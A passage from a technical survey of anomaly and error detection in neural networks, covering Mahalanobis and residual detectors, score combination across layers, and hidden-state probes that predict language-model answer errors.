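In *Finding Pegasus*, Nathan, Nikolaou and Lahav (2025) name the two kinds of displacement in the table. Many detectors first compress the data to a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface that represents most normal points well. An on-manifold anomaly lies in an extreme or sparse part of that surface. An off-manifold anomaly lies away from it, so compressing and reconstructing the anomaly gives a large error.

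Their example describes horses by height, weight and number of pairs of wings. Height and weight are strongly correlated, and no ordinary horse has wings, so the manifold is nearly the height–weight plane. A tiny prehistoric horse and the largest horse on record lie in that plane, far from the other horses. Density or neighbour distances within the plane can detect them, but their reconstruction error is almost zero. Pegasus, a winged horse of average height and weight, projects into the middle of the ordinary horses, so only reconstruction error can detect him.

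Nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor and Gaussian fits are on-manifold methods when applied to compressed data. Methods that use residuals from principal components or from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, are off-manifold. Whether an anomaly is on or off the manifold depends partly on which manifold is chosen, because keeping more principal axes can turn an off-manifold anomaly into an on-manifold one.

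Nathan and colleagues recommend running one method of each kind with the same manifold. They report that, on images of handwritten digits, this improved recall (the share of anomalies found) by as much as 16% compared with just adding isolation forest, the best single method in their tests.

For the two displacements in the table, Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 axes catches about 4% of the anomalies on the wide axis and 76% of those on the narrow one, at a false positive rate of 1%. A builder could instead run a Mahalanobis score on the ten wide axes and a residual score on the rest, with each flagging 0.5% of normal inputs. Together the two scores flag at most 1% of normal inputs, and catch at least 81% of the wide-axis anomalies and 69% of the narrow-axis ones. The small loss on the narrow axis comes from the stricter threshold. The gain on the wide axis comes from measuring distance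 over only the ten wide axes, which avoids most of the noise in the full distance.

### Which networks suit Mahalanobis distance

The examples so far assume Gaussian data with a known covariance. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tests these detectors on real image networks, with ImageNet as the normal data and five other image collections as anomalies. The table gives the error rate on one population when the threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other correctly, averaged over the five collections.

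| Score | Average over 21 networks | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.6% | 38.0% | 60.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 42.3% | 30.1% | 55.0% |
| ViM (residual and logits) | 37.7% | 25.0% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.4% | 25.3% | 56.5% |
| Mahalanobis, vectors rescaled to length 1 | 37.6% | 27.1% | 50.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3% | 26.9% | 44.9% |

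The choice of network matters more than the choice of distance score, and the best score varies by network. The relative score lowered the error rate from 56.5% to 36.7% for EVA02 fine-tuned on a large version of ImageNet, but raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2. We would expect this if the cancelled directions held mostly noise in EVA02 and useful evidence in DINOv2, although the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

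Janiak and colleagues also tested how well networks detect anomalies using only some of the principal axes. One vision transformer detected them best using only the half of the axes with the least variance. Some other networks needed nearly all the axes, while others needed only a few. The average gap between anomalies and normal inputs was a poor guide to accuracy. One version of the BEiTv2 network had larger gaps than another but detected anomalies no better. This may be because, as in the unknown-direction calculation, a large gap doesn't help if the scores also spread widely.

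To predict which networks would do well, they combined two properties that they could measure on normal inputs alone. The first is local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If a ball of radius 1 around a point contains 25 others and a ball of radius 2 contains 100, doubling the radius has multiplied the count by $2^2$, so the local dimension is 2. With $r_j$ for the distance to the $j$th nearest neighbour, the usual estimate is

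$$\widehat{\text{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

*SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses the same estimate to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes, partly because plain nearest-neighbour distance is sensitive to differences in local dimension.

The second property is the slope of the within-class spectrum. Janiak and colleagues sort the within-class variances from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep negative slope means that inputs of one class vary mainly in a few directions.

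Across networks, the product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the performance of the Mahalanobis score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.72 for the relative score and 0.74 for the distance that ignores classes. Detection tended to be better when the product was closer to zero. Janiak and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If the normal data have few local dimensions, the classes must be compact for anomalies to stand out. The classes can be looser when there are many local dimensions, because the extra directions help to separate anomalies.

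The correlation is weak evidence for that explanation, which resembles the blessing of dimensionality. For a fixed slope, the product is closest to zero when the local dimension is low, so the result doesn't show that more local dimensions improve detection. Vector length may also affect the product. The slope is the drop in log variance per axis, so if two networks have the same ratio of largest to smallest variance, the one with the longer vector has the shallower slope. Larger networks usually have longer vectors and may detect anomalies better for other reasons.

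The product was also less useful for improving a given network. Janiak and colleagues replaced each representation $h$ with $h/\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}$, which leaves it unchanged at $\beta=0$ and rescales it to length 1 at $\beta=1$. They then used the product to choose $\beta$ without any anomalies. For most networks the rule picked a value where the product was large, the opposite of what the comparison between networks would suggest. They acknowledge that the correlation between networks need not determine the best $\beta$ within one. The chosen values gave an average error rate of 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for length 1, and were better for 13 networks, worse for six and equal for two. Rescaling to length 1 is therefore a simple default that performs almost as well, but it is worth comparing with the unscaled version if any held-out anomalies become available.

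### An outlier statistic that gains power with dimension

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *DOD*, use distance concentration to find outliers in a small batch of records with many coordinates. Let $d_{ik}$ be the distance between records $i$ and $k$ in a batch of $m$ records. They first measure how differently two records relate to all the others:

$$\delta_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{k\ne i,j}(d_{ik}-d_{jk})^2}.$$

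They then compare each record's row of these values with the median row:

$$t_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\delta_{ij}-\operatorname{median}_{l}\,\delta_{lj}\big)^2}.$$

A large $t_i$ marks record $i$ as an outlier. No step requires inverting a covariance matrix.

Suppose normal records have variance $\sigma_0^2$ per coordinate, outliers have variance $\sigma_1^2$, and their means differ by a root-mean-square $\delta$ per coordinate. In $n$ dimensions, two normal records are about $\sigma_0\sqrt{2n}$ apart, while a normal record and an outlier are about $\sqrt{n(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2+\delta^2)}$ apart. With both variances equal to 1 and $\delta=0.2$, these distances are 14.1 and 14.3 in 100 dimensions, and 141.4 and 142.8 in 10,000. The difference grows while the standard deviation of each distance stays near 1, so the difference becomes easier to detect. Lee and Jeon prove that, as $n$ grows,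 the smallest $t_i$ among the outliers exceeds the largest among the normal records with probability tending to 1.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The number of records stays fixed as the number of coordinates grows, and outliers are a minority.
- The coordinates have bounded fourth moments, which limits heavy tails, and only weak dependence on one another after some reordering.
- The averages over coordinates of the variances, squared means and squared mean differences settle to fixed values.
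- The outliers differ from normal records in average variance, or their squared mean difference per coordinate does not shrink to zero.

If only the means differ, the last assumption makes the total displacement grow like $\sqrt n$, much faster than the $n^{1/4}$ required for detection by distance. The result is therefore another case where nearly every coordinate shifts, and it does not remove the disadvantage of not knowing the shift's direction.

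The theorem also needs an extra condition when there is only one outlier. If $\sigma_1^2+\delta^2=\sigma_0^2$, the outlier is, to leading order, as far from each normal record as normal records are from each other. The guaranteed margin is then zero even though both the mean and the variance differ, for example when $\sigma_0^2=1$, $\sigma_1^2=0.75$ and $\delta=0.5$. Two or more such outliers can be detected from the distances between them.

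Lee and Jeon tested the statistic on simulated batches of 30 records, three of them outliers, with 500 coordinates per record. When the displacement was $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ and the coordinates were independent, the statistic detected every outlier with almost no false alarms. They also reduced the displacement to $500^{1/4}\approx4.7$ and cut the outliers' variance to a quarter of the normal value. The statistic again detected every outlier, but a version based on inner products detected none because it does not respond to differences in variance.

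The reduced variance explains the difference. The outliers lay about 25 units from normal records, while normal records lay about 32 units from one another, so the outliers were unusually close. Lee and Jeon did not try the smaller displacement with equal variances, the case where the $n^{1/4}$ rule predicts difficulty.

The results on real data depended heavily on the batch. One test mixed 42 samples of one type of lymphoma with two samples of other types, each with 4,026 gene measurements. The version with the strictest control of false alarms found both outliers in all 200 trials and flagged no normal samples. When there were no outliers, it flagged at least one sample in 1.5% of trials.

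The same version found the odd photograph in 97.5% of trials with ten photographs of one person and one of somebody else. But when all ten photographs showed the same person, it flagged at least one of them in 94.5% of trials, above the 70% limit Lee and Jeon had set. Photographs with different expressions and lighting are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumption that normal records are all about equally far apart.

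Someone monitoring a network usually has thousands of normal inputs and must judge new ones as they arrive. The theorem doesn't cover a reference set that grows with the dimension, and computing the statistic requires every pairwise distance in the batch. The statistic is better suited to a small set of long records, such as a few dozen suspicious inputs that a builder wants to examine together.

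## Combining scores and layers to tell types of input apart

As a compromise between a single score and the whole representation, a detector can combine a handful of scores from several layers or methods, using a simple classifier or a statistical test. Since K density ratios are enough to tell K kinds of anomaly from normal inputs, a few well-chosen scores could provide most of the separation that 2,048 features do, and fitting a classifier to them takes far fewer labelled examples. The difficulty is finding scores that don't repeat the same information.

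### When a second score helps

Suppose two scores are Gaussian with variance 1 in each population, and both average 1.5 higher for errors than for normal inputs. Each has an AUROC of 0.86 by itself and catches 20% of errors at a false positive rate of 1%. How much better the pair does depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two scores within each population. The Mahalanobis distance between the means is $D=1.5\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, which gives these results for the best combination:

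| Correlation | AUROC of the pair | Errors caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 20% |

If the two scores are independent, a normal input that gets a high value on one rarely gets a high value on the other, and the pair catches twice as many errors. A second score that duplicates the first adds nothing.

Real scores are rarely equally good. If the existing score shifts by $d_1$ and the new one by $d_2$, then

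$$D^2=d_1^2+\frac{(d_2-\rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The last term is the new score's entire contribution. It is zero when $d_2=\rho d_1$, so a new score's own AUROC is a poor guide to what it adds. For example, if an existing score has a shift of 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and $\rho=0.5$, then a new score with a shift of 1 adds nothing, despite its own AUROC of 0.76. A new score with no shift has an AUROC of 0.5, but it raises the AUROC of the pair to 0.95, as the unshifted coordinate does for the tilted ellipses.

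These figures assume the best possible weights. With badly chosen weights, two scores can separate the inputs less well than one. For example, if the second score is independent of the first and has no shift between the two types of input, adding it at equal weight lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.84.

### Combining a test from each layer

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, set out a general recipe for combining layers without any labelled anomalies:

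1. Run the network on the input, and record the predicted label and the representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, compute a statistic that measures how unusual the representation is for inputs with that label.
3. Convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of normal inputs with the same predicted label whose statistic is at least as large.
4. Combine the p-values into one.
5. Flag the input if the result is below a threshold set on normal inputs.

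Their own statistic uses the classes of the $k$ nearest normal examples. If $k_i$ of these neighbours belong to class $i$, and that class usually makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the neighbours, the statistic is

$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

Suppose images labelled "cat" usually have nine cats and one fox among their ten nearest neighbours. An image with exactly that mixture gets $T=0$, and one with five cats and five foxes gets $T=5.1$. The third step matters because whether 5.1 is unusual may differ between layers. The p-values of normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so the builder can compare p-values across layers.

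For the fourth step, Raghuram and colleagues mainly use Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. It assumes the tests are independent, but tests on different layers of a network usually aren't. If three independent layers each give a p-value of 0.05, Fisher's method correctly combines them into 0.006. If the three layers are copies of one another, it still gives 0.006, although the correct answer is 0.05. The harmonic mean, which they offer as an alternative for dependent tests, gives 0.05 in that case. Setting the threshold on normal inputs keeps the false positive rate correct with either method, but Fisher's method still gives too much weight to evidence that several layers share.

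The framework also computes a p-value for every other class the input might belong to. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the network labels it "cat", its representations should look unusual for a cat but ordinary for a dog. Two numbers can therefore distinguish several kinds of input:

| Input | p-value for the predicted class | Highest p-value for another class |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | High | Low |
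| Misclassified | High | High |
| Adversarial | Low | High |
| Out-of-distribution | Low | Probably low |

Raghuram and colleagues give the first three rows. The last entry is an inference from the fact that an OOD input belongs to none of the classes. They built one score for adversarial inputs, the logarithm of the second number divided by the first, and another for OOD inputs, which uses only the first. They did not use the pair of numbers to sort a mixed stream of inputs.

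The two scores were tested separately on small networks for photographs, house numbers and handwritten digits. On adversarial inputs, the method did better than five others in almost every case. On out-of-distribution inputs, it beat two methods that also used no anomalies, but not a Mahalanobis detector that had been trained on some. Those training anomalies came from the same source as the test anomalies, though from different classes, and few people building a detector would have such data.

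### What early and late layers detect

In *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used only two layers, usually an early one and the logits. They fitted a boundary around the normal training data for each class and layer, then averaged the two resulting scores. In a preliminary experiment with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the early layer alone gave acceptable results for OOD inputs and random noise, and the logit layer alone did so for a few adversarial attacks.

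Their explanation is that an adversarial image is almost identical to a normal one, so its early-layer representations also look normal, and the difference appears only after more processing. A photograph from another source differs in its colours and textures, which early layers already respond to.

Equal weights came close to the best result on all the anomalies tested. However, the early layer was chosen using a set of OOD images, so the detector depends partly on known anomalies. Averaging also hides which layer produced the unusual score, a clue to whether the input is OOD or adversarial.

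A newer experiment also covers misclassifications. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, fine-tuned two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. VGG16, a convolutional network, reached 77.0% accuracy, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 reached 86.6%.

The MACS method compresses the activations at 13 layers of VGG16 or 25 of ViT-B/16 and sorts them into clusters. It estimates class probabilities at every layer from the classes that usually occur in each cluster. These probabilities form a table with one row per class and one column per layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this table and the typical table for the predicted class. MACS builds the typical table from training images that the network labelled correctly and confidently.

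They compared MACS with the MSP and with feature squeezing, which measures how much the network's output changes when filters simplify the image. The OOD inputs were photographs of scenes and house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind of bad input from normal input.

| Bad inputs | VGG16: MSP | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: squeezing | ViT-B/16: MSP | ViT-B/16: MACS | ViT-B/16: squeezing |
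|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifications | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| House numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PGD attack | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| BIM attack | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

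The MSP is the best of the three for detecting misclassifications, but it is close to chance for PGD and BIM attacks. Capelli and colleagues ran these two attacks until the network was confident in the wrong label, whereas their Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks only just changed the label, which left the network's confidence low. This difference may explain why Zhao and colleagues found the logits adequate for only some attacks, although their detector measured distance from typical logits rather than confidence.

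Feature squeezing is a strong competitor to MACS, but its slowest filter makes it take 180 to 290 times as long as running the network once, whereas MACS takes about one to three times as long.

In practice, a builder doesn't know which kind of bad input will arrive next, so Capelli and colleagues also set one threshold for each method that accepted 95% of correctly classified normal images. On ViT-B/16, MACS did best but still accepted an average of 53% of the corrupted, OOD and adversarial inputs, compared with 57% for feature squeezing and 60% for the MSP. MACS also reduces up to 25 layers to one number. The results in the table suggest that combining MACS with the MSP could help, since a high MSP with a low MACS score would point to an attack like PGD, but the study did not test this.

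Weights learned from one type of anomaly can fail badly on another. An older detector computes a Mahalanobis score at each layer and combines the scores using logistic regression, which learns the weights from labelled normal and anomalous inputs. On ViT-B/16, where it had only 25 scores to combine, its AUROC for detecting scenes was 0.99 when the training anomalies were scenes. When they were house numbers, the AUROC fell to 0.03, so the detector nearly always ranked scenes as more normal than the normal images. The simplified version, which uses only the layer before the logits and needs no anomalies for training, reached 0.97.

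### Scores that repeat the softmax confidence

The MSP may already be good at finding misclassifications, so Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied which second score would improve it most for confident errors by ImageNet classifiers. They compared different ways of measuring distance in the layer before the logits, first alone and then combined with the MSP.

When Shin and Kim used distance alone, measuring it from an input's predicted class instead of from all the training data raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with the MSP, the same change raised the AUROC by only about 0.2 points. They conclude that distance mostly measures how well the input fits its class, which the MSP already reflects. In their view, the useful part is the residual outside the main principal axes.

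Their detector, CANARY, removes the 512 axes with the most variance. It then finds the distance from the input's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the MSP into p-values, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them as

$$S=w\log s_m+(1-w)\log s_r.$$

With $w=\tfrac12$, this ranks inputs in the same order as Fisher's method. Shin and Kim instead chose the $w$ that gave the best AUROC on clean validation images. They tested the detector on 77 sets of altered or unusual images for each of five networks. The sets covered 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and drawings and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct labels from wrong ones.

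| Network | MSP, clean images | Weight on the MSP | MSP, 77 test sets | CANARY, 77 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

The gains are small but consistent. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as the MSP's in 379 of the 385 comparisons, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as an increase from 0.813 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4 on renditions. Gains tended to be larger for networks with a weaker MSP. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08.

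The formula for two scores shows how correlated they must be. On ViT-B/16, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 and the residual distance had 0.747. If both scores were Gaussian, combining them would give about 0.91 if they were independent, and no improvement over the MSP alone if their correlation were 0.57. The actual result was close to the second case.

Shin and Kim's evidence that the gain comes from the residual is less convincing. When they varied the number of axes removed from none to 90%, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where the total gain was 0.0079, removing up to 512 axes changed it by less than 0.001. A full-space distance, with no axes removed, evidently adds almost as much as one limited to the residual. They explain that whatever the MSP already covers doesn't affect the combined score. That is plausible, but it means a full-space distance only partly repeats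 the MSP. Removing the main axes mostly reduces the computation needed for the neighbour search.

Comparing the input with its predicted class seems to matter more on difficult images. On the natural photographs, the class-specific distance improved the MSP for every network, while a distance from all the training data lowered the AUROC for ViT-B/16. CANARY can't detect an error that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, such as a blurred cat lying among correctly labelled foxes.

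In a smaller study, *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and measured how well several scores detected its 708 test errors. The study found that adding the distance from the average of correctly labelled images in the predicted class made detection worse.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |
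| Distance alone | 0.8224 |

Logistic regression set the weights for the combined scores. It could have matched the pair by giving distance a weight of zero, so the drop from 0.9235 to 0.8814 comes from the fitting and doesn't prove that distance adds no information. The regression was fitted on only 1,000 images, including 76 errors, and it optimises the predicted probabilities of error, not their ranking. Shin and Kim tuned a single weight directly for AUROC on 25,000 images at a time, with thousands of errors. Gogulapati's distance was also cruder, since it ignored correlations between features.

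The three-score combination also accepted fewer images than entropy when Gogulapati chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5% with high statistical confidence. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the thresholds, the combination accepted 80.6% of test images and entropy accepted 84.8%. With only 250, no threshold for the combination met the requirement. The study covers one network, one training run and no shifted data, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on unusual images, where Shin and Kim found most of their benefit.

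### Why two features can beat many

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, provide stronger evidence against long vectors. Their detector uses a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. It adds increasing amounts of noise to the input, collects the model's predictions $\epsilon_t$, and reduces them to two features:

$$f_1=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2,\qquad f_2=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_{t+1}-\epsilon_t\rVert^2.$$

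Two measurements describe each image: the size of a diffusion model's predictions and how abruptly they change. The anomaly score is a smoothed distance, in this two-dimensional space, to the nearest of about 100 normal reference images. The same diffusion model is used for every task without retraining.

The new detector's average AUROC over 12 pairs of normal and OOD datasets was 0.937, compared with 0.931 for the best method that used the full training sets of 50,000 to 163,000 images. The new detector was better on five pairs, worse on six and equal on one. Li and colleagues also report that the two features performed better than higher-dimensional alternatives.

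They explain this by the original curse of dimensionality, which is that covering a space takes more examples as the number of dimensions grows. A square 20 units wide needs only about 400 reference points spaced one unit apart. A shortage of examples also harms detectors that don't try to cover the space.

Suppose anomalies are shifted three standard deviations from the normal mean, entirely within two features, and a detector scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance. Using only those two features gives an AUROC of 0.95. Adding 48 irrelevant features lowers it to 0.72, even with the exact covariance. Estimating the covariance from 100 normal inputs lowers the AUROC further, to about 0.66.

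This advantage depends on the two features capturing how the inputs differ. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomaly, the AUROC was only 0.547. Both datasets show everyday objects, and two totals over the whole image probably can't identify the object, even with more reference images.

The result shows that the final comparison should use few numbers when there are few reference examples. High-dimensional representations may still be useful, because both features summarise a very large number of noise predictions. A builder with 100 reference inputs should look for a few good features, while one with thousands of labelled errors can train a classifier to find the direction that separates them in a longer vector.

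### Testing whether a new score adds anything

The test has to measure what the new score contributes beyond the existing ones. Its AUROC alone doesn't, as both the formula and the experiments show. The following procedure needs labelled examples of the errors or anomalies in question:

1. Divide the labelled inputs into separate parts for fitting and testing. If the new score compares inputs with stored examples, those examples need a part of their own. Otherwise an input may find itself among its neighbours and look too normal.

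2. Fit the existing score and the combination on the same inputs. Tuning one weight for AUROC is a good start, because a weight of zero on the new score restores the existing ranking. If the best weight is close to zero, the new score adds little in that combination.

3. Compare the two on the same test inputs. Draw the test inputs again at random, with repeats, many times, and calculate the difference in AUROC each time. If the difference is often negative, the gain may be chance. Comparing on the same inputs makes small gains easier to detect, because much of the random variation affects both AUROCs equally.

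4. Run a shuffled control, this time shuffling the new score instead of the labels. Sort the inputs by the existing score, divide them into narrow bands, and shuffle the new score within each band. This keeps its relationship with the existing score but breaks any further link with errors.

5. Repeat the comparison for each kind of bad input. In Capelli and colleagues' results, a score that adds nothing for misclassifications could still be the only one that detects PGD attacks, and an average over all kinds might hide this.

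If AUROC drops at the third step, as it did in Gogulapati's study, the builder should try a simpler combination or fit the combination on more data before rejecting the score.

If different kinds of bad input need different responses, the builder should run the same comparison between those kinds, without the normal inputs. A distance score might not help separate blurred cats and X-rays from correctly labelled images, because the model's confidence is already low on both kinds of bad input. But it could still be the only score that separates the blurred cats from the X-rays.

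## Reading errors from the internal activations of language models

Most of the detectors described so far monitored image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A model with 32 layers that processes 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, each usually a few thousand numbers long. Researchers train probes on some of these hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong.

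### Training a probe

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers and save what it writes.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, either by matching it against the known answer or by asking another language model to judge. Matching can reject a right answer in unexpected words, and a judge makes mistakes of its own.
3. Save the hidden state at one token from every layer. The last token of the question lets the system withhold an answer before writing it, but its hidden state can't depend on which answer the model then happens to sample. The hidden state at a token in the answer can.
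4. Fit a linear classifier for each layer, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on separate development questions.
5. Measure the AUROC on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the fit as

$$\min_{\theta,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

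where $h_i$ is the hidden state for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The sum penalises answers on the wrong side of the hyperplane. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small to limit overfitting, since there are often fewer answers than coordinates. The probe flags a new answer when $\theta\cdot h+b$ falls below a threshold.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes an alternative setup in which the researcher pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer and takes the model's hidden state at the last token of each question-answer pair. The model therefore processes answers that it may not have generated.

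### Scores computed from the output

The main alternatives are scores that need only the model's output. Answer probability is usually the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. P(True) compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when it is asked whether its answer is right.

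Answer probability depends on wording as well as content, since "Paris" and "The city is Paris" are different series of tokens. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, use a second network to check whether two answers imply each other. If a share $q_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, then

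$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c.$$

If ten sampled answers split 5, 3 and 2 among three cities, their semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten name the same city, the entropy is zero, even if that city is wrong.

### The 2024 study of tokens, error types and transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token makes a large difference to error detection. If the model writes a long sentence saying that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the most useful hidden state is at the end of "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence. The table gives AUROCs for trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test gender bias (WinoBias) and maths problems.

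| Method | Mistral-7B: trivia | Mistral-7B: bias | Mistral-7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: bias | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
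| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe does best in every column when applied to the exact answer token, though its lead over the lowest logit is only 0.04 on trivia with Llama 3. At the other tokens, it sometimes does worse than the lowest logit.

Orgad and colleagues also tried to predict the type of error. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to separate each pattern from the others. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

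The study's third experiment used ten datasets, training probes on one and testing them on another. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the study counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed ranking is still informative. Someone using the probe without labels for the new dataset wouldn't know to reverse the ranking. Even with this allowance, the transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest logit, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

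### Probes and scores on newer models

Phillips and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, 700 of them for training, and took the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe and semantic entropy |
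|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Medical exams (MedicalQA) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On average, the probe beats answer probability on all three datasets but not semantic entropy, which requires ten extra answers to every question. The results vary widely between models. On trivia, the probe scored 0.89 for Qwen3, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy, but only 0.75 for Ministral, compared with 0.82.

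Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to an entropy score generally helps. With semantic entropy, however, the combination had a higher AUROC in five of the twelve pairings of model and dataset and a lower one in seven. One likely reason for these mixed results is that they fitted the combination on the same 700 answers as the probe. A probe with thousands of weights looks more accurate than it is on its own training data, so the combination relies on it too much. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. With only 150 test questions per dataset, each AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.06.

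Results also depend on the task. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), which tests detectors on many kinds of text from Qwen3-8B, an internal-state detector called PRISM had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for length-adjusted token entropy. Its lead was large on trivia (0.88 and 0.76), but it was close to chance on two programming datasets (0.52 and 0.58). However, a simple probe can still predict programming errors. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting, before the model writes any code, whether its first attempt at a programming task will pass. Using only the length of the task description gives 0.66.

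A probe can predict errors well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything wrong with a particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this in models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. A predictor using log probabilities and simple features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.681, and adding hidden states raised it by only about 0.05.

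The same work then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty couldn't help tell them apart. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the log probabilities and question features. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same stretch of text reached 75%. Anyone training a probe should therefore compare it with one classifier that is given only the question and another that is given only the text of the answer.

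### What the extra dimensions contribute

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from a single direction. They supplied right and wrong answers to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer probability (perplexity) | 0.533 |
| P(True) | 0.660 |
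| Projection onto the difference of the means | 0.834 |
| The same direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Fisher discriminant with a regularised covariance | 0.920 |
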